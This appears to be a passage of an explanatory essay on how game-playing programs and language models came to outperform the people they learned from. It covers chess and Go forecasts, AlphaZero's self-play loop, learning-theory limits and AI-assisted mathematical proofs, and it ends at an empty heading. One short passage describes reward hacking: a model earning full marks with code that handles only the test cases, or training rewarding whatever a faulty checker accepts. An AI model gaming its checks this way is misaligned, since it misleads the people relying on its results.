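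Computer chess ratings rose steadily as computers got faster. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. According to Hsu, Anantharaman and their co-authors, programmers found in the 1970s that each extra turn of look-ahead added about 200 rating points. Each extra turn also required examining about six times as many positions, provided the program skipped lines that could not affect its choice. Doubling a computer's speed therefore added about 200 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 77 points. If speed doubles at regular intervals, ratings climb in a straight line.

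Mac Hack Six had a rating of 1243 in 1967. The best programs reached about 1600 in 1974 and 1850 in 1978, Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990. The average gain from 1967 to 1990 was 57 points a year. At that pace, a program would have reached Kasparov's rating of 2795 in 1994.

In 1986, Levy had also arrived at 1994 by extrapolating ratings from 1967 to 1985. He was predicting eight years ahead and missed by three. He evidently didn't trust the result, because in the 1989 poll he gave a date twenty years later. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings again in their 1995 AI textbook and correctly predicted 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). They were predicting only two years ahead, which is much easier than predicting eight.

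Forecasting from hardware speed alone was less reliable. Deep Thought's designers expected a successor in 1992 that would examine a billion positions a second and might well be stronger than any human in history. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives Deep Blue's 1997 speed as 200 million positions a second, about 267 times Deep Thought's. If each sixfold increase in speed added 200 rating points, Deep Blue should have been rated near 3200, or 400 points above Kasparov. It beat him 3½ to 2½, the score expected from a lead of about 60 points. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but Levy (1997) also judged Deep Blue to be one of the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, rather than far above them.

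How accurate the forecasters look also depends on which milestone is used. The poll asked about beating the champion, so 1997 is the fair date for scoring it. But by rating, the best program did not overtake the best human until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). As a forecast of when programs would be reliably better than people, the poll's mean of 2005 was only a year early.

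### Go and the other games

Go programs were still very weak in 1997. The best one won NT$250,000 that year for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. That July, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told Wired it would take about ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his era, by four games to one in March 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut's prediction and about two years after Coulom's. Both had overestimated the wait by a factor of about five, a slightly larger error than Simon's in the other direction.

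Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that two less famous forecasters came much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, one year too early. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

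Specialists who forecast many games at once also did well, partly because their forecasts were less detailed. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Tsan-sheng Hsu, 2015) lists the levels they expected programs to reach by 2000 and by 2010. Among the games they expected programs to solve by 2010, their main mistake was Othello. Solving a game means working out its result under perfect play, and by 2015 researchers had done this for Othello only on a smaller board. Hsu also remarked, on slides dated 22 October 2015, that Go had seen no major breakthrough since 2012. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none earlier that month, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016.

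| Game | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1957 | Champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Chess | Levy, 1968 | No program beats him by 1978 | He won in 1978 | None |
| Chess | Levy's rating trend, 1986 | Champion in 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Chess | Kasparov, 1988 | No grandmaster loses before 2000 | Larsen lost in 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
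| Chess | 43 experts, 1989 (median) | Champion in about 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Chess | Hyatt, 1993 | Champion in 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13–23 years too late |
| Chess | Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Champion in 1997 | 1997 | None |
| Draughts (8 × 8) | Specialists, 1990 | Better than any human by 2000 | Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994 | Little or none |
| Draughts (8 × 8) | Specialists, 2000 | Solved by 2010 | Solved in 2007 | None |
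| Backgammon | Specialists, 1990 | Better than any human by 2000 | Programs at champion level in the 1990s | Little or none |
| Go | Hut, 1997 | Perhaps 100 years | 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| Go | Specialists, 2000 | Still amateur in 2010 | Amateur first dan in 2010 | None |
| Go | Yamashita, 2011 | Superhuman in 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Go | Coulom, 2014 | About 10 years | 2016 | 8 years too late |
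| Go | Bowling, 2015 | At most 5 years | 2016 | None |
| Poker | Specialists, 1990 and 2000 | On neither list | Two-player limit hold'em essentially solved in 2015 | No forecast to score |

Backgammon's milestone is the hardest of these to put a date on. The program BKG9 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in July 1979, but luck with the dice affects a short match so much that the score is weak evidence of who was stronger.

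The table only partly supports the premise that games proved easier than experts expected. The premise holds for the forecasts by Kasparov, Hyatt, Hut and Coulom, but not for those by the two men who started the forecasting, and most of the specialists' forecasts were about right. An account that includes Go but leaves out chess selects the cases that came early.

### How surprising was AlphaGo?

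Brundage, who works on AI policy, published his argument the day before the match with Lee Sedol began. He thought AlphaGo was an impressive achievement, but less surprising than the press suggested. The claim that experts had thought it was a decade away rested on a few remarks like Coulom's, and he knew of no rigorous attempt to survey them. He reports that at a gathering of game-AI researchers about a year earlier, people had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

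Much of Brundage's argument concerns hardware. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs neural networks fastest. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, or roughly from amateur to professional strength. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and he thought the smallest AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's Go program had one or two.

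Brundage then made his own forecast by extending the relationship between GPUs and rating to the longer thinking time of a championship match. He got a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level, which suggested that extra computing alone might be enough to match him. DeepMind was also improving the program, and its head, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident, so Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

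His case has weaknesses, some of which he concedes. AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend, which had slowed after 2011 and picked up again shortly before the Fan Hui match. AlphaGo also outplayed every earlier program even with its look-ahead search switched off, so better methods must account for part of the gain. Yamashita and Bowling are as much a hand-picked sample as Coulom, since someone looking back in 2016 could always have found a person who had guessed right.

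Coulom based his estimate on the pace he knew, set by small teams with modest computers. He mainly failed to foresee that a rich company would put more than a dozen researchers and hundreds of chips on the problem. Machines mastered Go sooner than expected, but this is poor evidence that doing so took less work and computing power than people had thought.

### How wide is the human range?

Forecasters also disagree about how long machines take to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between a dull person and Einstein should be small compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. Slate Star Codex illustrates the consequence with an AI that might match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and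 Einstein the next day.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to superhuman level in 2006, though the early ratings are unreliable. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the figure for Go at more than 30 years. AI Impacts reports that programs needed more than 30 years for draughts, and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Image classification is the exception, as programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

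This evidence counts against Yudkowsky less than it appears to, because his claim is about differences between brains, and most of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes from practice. Magnus Carlsen went from a rating of about 2000 to grandmaster strength as a teenager, with the same brain throughout. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that general intelligence might behave differently from board games because training has less effect on it.

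The same page also explains why a wide range of human ability would reveal little about how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so some people will perform far below the best however hard the design is to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it.

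Slate Star Codex suggests that chess may be a special case because brains did not evolve to play it. A child whose gaming computer runs only Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be very slow however fast the computer was. Perhaps weak chess players use their brains about that inefficiently, and strong players waste less. But the essay notes that driving is a problem for this idea, because it uses abilities that brains did evolve for, and self-driving cars had still spent years between the worst human drivers and the best when the essay was written.

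AlphaGo's hardware suggests another way to reconcile the two views: the time taken to reach a milestone depends on the speed of progress as well as the amount of progress needed. The largest version of AlphaGo had 40 times as many CPUs and 280 times as many GPUs as the smallest. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, a small team would have waited between 11 and 16 years for an increase of that size, but DeepMind bought it all at once. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game. By the following March, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol.

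## How does a learner come to beat the people it learned from?

AlphaGo first trained on records of human games, yet it later beat Lee Sedol. This seems odd, because imitation learning penalises a learner for departing from the human's move, even when its own move is better. Learners get past human level in three ways. A network that copies many people can average out their separate mistakes, search can correct a mediocre judgement by looking ahead, and reinforcement learning can train the learner on a score instead of human examples.

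### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They trace this to low-temperature sampling. The network gives each move a probability, which reflects how often people played it in similar positions. Sampling at temperature *T* means raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the network varies its moves as much as the people did, and near 0 it almost always plays the most popular move.

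Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the imitator also finds the best move 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 90% of the time, and at 0.25, 99.7%. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, and it helps here because they make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake and 40% choose the best move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the imitator's success rate from 40% to 31%.

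Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model follows each expert on the subjects that expert knows best, and skill generalisation, in which it puts together knowledge that no single expert has. To study all three, they trained a model on data that simulated experts wrote from a web of linked facts. Several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model surpass its sources. But all three effects still draw on what the experts supply. A vote, for example, makes a group's good habits more reliable but can't produce a move that nobody in the group would consider.

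### Looking ahead, and learning without a teacher

Deep Blue surpassed its teachers mostly through search. Its designers, with help from grandmasters, wrote a formula that scored a position on features such as material and king safety. The formula was far cruder than Kasparov's judgment, but the machine applied it to positions many turns ahead. It then worked backward from those scores to choose a move, assuming that each side would play its own best move. For example, a capture that wins a bishop scores well at first, but if it allows checkmate two turns later, even a crude formula can score the resulting position correctly.

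TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, relied mostly on learning. It used a small network to estimate the chance of winning from a backgammon position. The network started with random weights, and the program played against itself and updated its estimates much as the noughts-and-crosses learner did. The first version was given only the rules and the raw board, and after 300,000 games it was about as good as the best existing programs. Tesauro then added hand-designed features and ran 1.5 million games. That version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Backgammon suits this method because the dice keep leading the program into positions it would not have chosen. Chess and Go have no dice, so a program that plays itself can repeat a narrow set of games.

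### AlphaZero, step by step

DeepMind's AlphaZero combined the two approaches and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a loop with four parts.

1. **The network.** It takes a position and produces a probability *p*(*a*) for each legal move *a*, and a value *v* between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win) for the player to move. With random weights, both are useless.

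2. **The search.** From the current position, the program runs several hundred simulations. Each simulation follows moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a new position, asks the network for that position's value, and passes the value back up, changing its sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. At every step it follows the move with the highest

   *Q*(*a*) + *k* *p*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

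   where *Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after move *a*, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried that move, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *k* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes or that the search has neglected, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The search's verdict, π(*a*), is the share of visits that each move received.

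3. **Self-play.** The program picks moves according to π for both sides until the game ends. The result *z* is 1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move in each position.

4. **Training.** Gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce

   loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss penalises value estimates that differ from the game's result. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's, so it trains the network to guess immediately what the search took hundreds of simulations to work out. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

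The search therefore takes the place of the human teacher. It usually chooses better moves than the network alone, the network learns to imitate those choices, and the next search starts from a better network. The examples the network learns from improve as it does, unlike a fixed set of recorded human games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics said the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match in 2018 under conditions closer to those of computer tournaments.

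| Program | How it judges a position | How far it relies on search |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | A formula that people wrote | 200 million positions a second |
| TD-Gammon | A network trained by self-play | Two or three turns at most |
| AlphaZero | A network trained by self-play with search | 80,000 chess positions a second |

Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second in the same test, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's better judgement made up for its much slower search. AlphaZero was also less specialised than its rivals, learning chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one design. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. It slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program, without exploiting the symmetry of the Go board.

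### One round on a pile of counters

A small game shows how the improvement happens. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With four counters left, the right move is to take one. That leaves three, and whether the opponent takes one or two, the first player can take the rest.

Suppose the network hasn't learned this. It gives every unfinished position a value of 0, and in the starting position it wrongly gives taking two a probability of 0.6 and taking one 0.4. In every other position, it gives the available moves equal probabilities. Suppose also that *k* is 1, that the network's first evaluation of a position counts as a visit, and that ties are broken in favour of taking one.

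The first simulation starts by taking two counters, the second starts by taking one, and both return 0. The fifth goes further along the line that begins with taking two and reaches a position where the opponent has taken the last two counters. That is a loss, so the average for taking two falls to −1/3. The remaining five simulations all start by taking one, and the last three end in wins.

| After ten simulations | Take one | Take two |
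|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, *p* | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Visits | 7 | 3 |
| Average value, *Q* | +0.43 | −0.33 |
| Training target, π | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The search has reversed the network's ranking of the two moves. Suppose the program takes one counter and goes on to win, so *z* = 1. Without the penalty on large weights, the loss for the starting position is (1 − 0)² − (0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6) ≈ 1.79. If training moves the network's probabilities to 0.5 each and its value to 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.33.

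Training also lowers the value of the position with three counters, because the player who faced it lost. If the network gives that position −0.2 in the next round, the search will score taking one counter at +0.2 the first time it tries that move, before it has looked at any ending. With larger piles, the same process would gradually teach the network that six counters is a losing position for the player to move, and then that nine is too, without being told the pattern.

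### Games with hidden information

Chess and Go players see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, and players of the board game Stratego hide the ranks of their pieces. In these games, the value of a position depends partly on what the opponent believes, and a good player has to bluff unpredictably. Simple self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on a good one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that has settled on rock will learn to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. The safe strategy is to choose at random, playing each a third of the time, and a learner that only tries to beat its latest opponent may never find it.

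DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, reduced this circling by penalising the learner for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once play settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and training repeats. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible Stratego states at about 10⁵³⁵ and reports that DeepNash ranked third on Gravon, an online platform for the game. That is expert but not superhuman play. Gravon's owner, Thorsten Jungblut, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many players had thought no program would ever compete even in the top ten.

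In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues spent a few thousand dollars training a Stratego program far stronger than the best humans, using self-play combined with search during the game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play Generals.io, an online war game with hidden information. Its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. The program topped all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Only the second match is short enough for luck to matter.

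### From games to proofs and programs

A learner has no opponent in mathematics, but a computer can check its proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. A computer can also check code by running it on test cases.

In a common form of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a language model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

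This is why such models start from human text, while AlphaZero could start from random weights. Random chess moves produce a winner fairly often, but random symbols almost never form a proof. Imitation makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning then builds on those successes. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a language model that had learned only to continue text. It used automatic checks, mainly on mathematics and code, and showed the model no worked examples. The model's single-attempt score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

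A checker is also useful after training, because it lets a program discard bad attempts. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes strategies and Lean verifies the steps. The system solved nine open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such a system can make many wrong guesses and still succeed, as long as one guess is right and the checker can identify it.

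### Open problems in 2026

Larger results came quickly. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes the company as saying that the tokens (units of text the model processes) needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which translated each argument into Lean. Willison (2026), who takes the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

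The October release gave a better idea of the failure rate. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each family stands for roughly one problem, the model made publishable progress on about one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Chen (2026) writes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

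Specialists had tried for decades to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, and one October result did so. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that within weeks mathematicians were competing to simplify the proof, often with AI help, and that a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, shortened it to three pages. So at least some of these proofs contain ideas that people can extract and use.

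The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, took a different kind of effort. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of ½. The zeros govern how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. In the summer, Anthropic had its model Claude attempt the problem. Claude failed, but raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% as a by-product. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalisation, made with Claude.

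Alpöge had guided the search for months. According to his account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), the search began in an easier setting and moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key step in the later part of the proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there is no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. The argument is correct, although nobody yet understands all of it.

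Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. A single exception refutes it, but proving that a space is an exception requires ruling out every possible smooth match. Mathematicians usually do this with an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two matching spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. A separate argument in the papers uses an invariant that Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison invites readers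 to use their own AIs to check that argument in Lean.

| Result | People's part | Scale | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Prepared the manuscripts with the model | About $2,000 of tokens, in total or for each | Lean proof of each |
| OpenAI's 372 families, October | Mostly a single prompt per result | About 4,000 problems; three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Lean proofs for some |
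| Riemann hypothesis, November | Months of expert guidance | 17 million lines of Lean | Several independent checkers |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, December | OpenAI credits an internal model | Six papers | Lean proof of one counterexample |

These results are far stronger evidence for the learner claim than another board game would be, because no expert could have supplied the answers for the model to copy. They are weaker evidence about how the models acquired the ability, because the companies have not published enough about the training to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of human text, and the Riemann proof also needed Alpöge.

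### When a condition is missing

All these successes had a checkable score, cheap attempts, stable rules and enough computation.

A faulty score is in some ways worse than none, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts. A chess result is hard to fake, but programs that check proofs can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Such bugs are one reason mathematicians ran the Riemann proof through several separately written checkers. A sound checker can also check the wrong thing. Scientific American reported in September that Lean had certified OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one,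 so the certificate did not show that the written proof was correct. In programming, a model can earn full marks by writing code that handles only the test cases. Where no score exists, as with many tasks that are hard to check, reinforcement learning has nothing to increase, and the learner has to fall back on imitating people.

A learner can't practice on AlphaZero's scale when each attempt takes a lot of time or money. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had taken a day, playing them one after another would have taken 120,000 years. Running many attempts at once helps with games and proofs, but nobody can found a million companies to see which decisions work. A simulator can sometimes stand in for the real task, as the Wrights' wind tunnel did for flight. One written for the game Generals.io produces more than 40 million frames a second on a single graphics processor. But the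 learner then masters the simulator, so it also learns any errors the simulator contains.

Practice under old rules misleads a learner when the rules change. Suppose the players of the counter game agree that whoever takes the last counter now loses. With two counters left, the trained network will take both and lose. The search would also look ahead under the wrong rules until somebody updated it. Retraining would fix a single change, but a learner that needs a million games to adjust will never do so if the rules change every thousand games. Even under fixed rules, practice can leave gaps, and people have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that self-play had not prepared the programs for.

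Too little computation can stop the improvement. If the search in the counter game had ended after five simulations instead of ten, the move of taking one counter would have had two visits and the move of taking two would have had three. The training target would have been 0.4 and 0.6, the same probabilities the network already gave those moves. Such a shortage is often temporary. Reaching superhuman play in Stratego cost only a few thousand dollars three years after a much larger company had fallen short of it. The shortage looks harder to overcome for parity on longer strings, which Sutskever's networks failed to learn.

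## Does theory guarantee that a flexible learner will succeed?

No known theorem guarantees that a flexible learner will master every bounded task, and some simple theorems show that it can't master literally every one. Theorems cited for and against the learner claim often seem to conflict because each applies to only one of the claim's conditions: good weights must exist, enough data must be obtainable, training must find the weights in a feasible time, and it must be possible to do the task better than the best people do.

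Room for improvement is the easiest of these to check. Noughts and crosses has none, and in prediction tasks noise limits how high anyone can score. Suppose the doctors who labelled a set of scans as healthy or diseased got one in ten wrong at random. Even somebody who was right about every patient would agree with only about 90% of the labels. If the best radiologist already agrees with 88%, a machine can score at most about two percentage points higher.

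### What a network can represent

The universal approximation theorem answers the question of whether good weights exist. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε above zero. The theorem is that some network with a single hidden layer,

*N*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ σ(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

stays within ε of *f* at every input in the set. Here σ is a fixed function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The numbers *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ determine which inputs switch unit *i* on, and *a*ᵢ determines how much that unit adds to the output. With a single input, the idea is easy to picture. Two units that switch on at slightly different points, with opposite signs, make a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any curve.

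The theorem sets no limit on the number of units. For a rule on 100 yes/no inputs, the crudest construction is just a lookup table with one unit for each combination of inputs that should get a "yes", which could mean around 10³⁰ units.

Some rules need far fewer hidden units. Parity on 31 bits, which Sutskever's networks failed to learn, needs only 31. Unit *i* switches on when at least *i* of the bits are ones, and the output is the sum of the units with alternating signs. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, meaning odd, and four give 0. The theorem doesn't help train such a network, because it includes no method for finding weights. It also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the chosen set.

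### How many examples are enough?

A standard result in learning theory answers the question about data. Suppose a learner has a finite list *H* of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. The examples are independent random draws from the same source as the future cases. If the number of examples *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases.

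The proof bounds the chance that a bad rule, one with an error rate above ε, fits all *m* examples. Such a rule fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits every example is at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

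A description of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, can specify any of 2^10,000 rules, so ln|*H*| is about 6,931. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the learner needs (6,931 + 3) / 0.01, or about 693,000 examples. Raising the confidence to 99.9% adds only about 390 examples, while halving the error doubles the total.

With 100 yes/no inputs, there are 2^100 possible combinations. A rule can answer yes or no to each combination, so if every rule is allowed, |*H*| is 2^(2^100). The formula then requires about 9 × 10³¹ examples, some 70 times the number of combinations. A learner with that much data could look up nearly every answer, so the guarantee is useless. A tighter formula would not help, because when every rule is allowed, exactly half of the rules that fit the data answer yes to any combination the learner has not yet seen.

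The bound is also a poor guide to how many examples real networks need. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can express up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so the bound would call for about 1.1 trillion examples. Large networks often do well with far fewer, presumably because training favours some rules heavily over others.

### No free lunch

Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the same difficulty with a puzzle. If 1 + 4 = 5, 2 + 5 = 12 and 3 + 6 = 21, what is 8 + 11? Multiplying the first number by one more than the second gives 96. Adding both numbers to the previous line's answer gives 40. Both rules fit all three examples, so the examples don't determine which rule is right.

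David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases when all possible rules count equally, a result known as "no free lunch." Suppose a task has three yes/no inputs, which make eight situations, and a learner has seen the right answers to six of them. Four rules fit those answers, one for each way of answering the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one of those rules, one right under two of them, and none right under the last. Its average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

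So no single learner does well at every bounded task, because somebody could always fill in the answers by tossing coins. This objection to the learner claim is correct but not very damaging, because people could not predict the unseen answers either, and hardly any of the rules in Wolpert's average could be a real task. A typical rule on 100 inputs takes about 10³⁰ bits to write down, far more than all the computers on Earth can store. Any task that a person can define belongs to a tiny and unusual minority of these rules.

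The usual reply to Wolpert is that real tasks are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, adds that a good model exists for any particular computable function. Success depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. For example, convolutional networks apply the same small detectors all over an image, which suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere.

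We can only learn from experience how wide a range of tasks one bias will suit. In 2016, Nautilus pointed out that a network excellent at recognising faces was useless for translation. Since then, a single design, the transformer, has handled both images and language. That supports the optimists, but it is empirical evidence, not a theoretical guarantee. Guerzhoy, following Hume, says that if learning from examples works at all, that is a contingent fact about the universe.

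### A short rule that nobody can learn

A learner may be unable to find a rule even if the rule has a short description. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that most cryptography relies on problems that are easy to pose and seem hard to solve. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is difficult.

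AES, a standard cipher, scrambles a 128-bit input using a secret 128-bit key. Predicting the first bit of the output from the input is a bounded task, and a modest network with the right weights could do it perfectly. There are 2^128 possible keys, so ln|*H*| is about 89 and the sample bound requires only about 9,200 examples.

A computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all, and nobody has published a method fast enough to be practical. A learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance, even without recovering the key, would have found a flaw that cryptographers have sought for decades.

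All this rests on belief, because according to benwr, basically no problems of this kind have been proved to be hard. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical result that lowered its long-term confidence in one family of codes, structured lattices. But the argument about learning doesn't depend on any particular cipher, since it requires only one such function to be hard.

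Failure by one training method is much weaker evidence that a task is unlearnable. Parity is hard for gradient descent, at least as Sutskever used it, but another method can learn it easily. In one version, the answer depends on whether an odd number of *certain* bits are ones, and the learner has to work out which bits count. Each example is a linear equation, so the schoolbook method of eliminating unknowns will almost certainly solve a 31-bit problem from about 40 examples in a fraction of a second.

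| Task | Could a feasible network do it? | Are there enough examples? | Does a known method find the solution? | Is there room above the best people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess | Yes | Yes, through self-play | Yes | Yes |
| Parity of 31 bits | Yes | Yes | Elimination does; Sutskever's training did not | Only in speed and slips |
| First bit of AES, secret key | Yes | Yes, about 9,200 | No, as far as anyone knows | Yes |
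| Coin-toss answers on 100 inputs | No | No | No | In principle |

If the cipher is as strong as it seems, the AES task refutes the learner claim as worded, because scores above human performance are possible but no learner can reach them. Someone with the key can do the task perfectly, but that person has information the learner lacks. Without the key, even the best person scores only 50%, the same as the learner.

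### The strongest positive theorems

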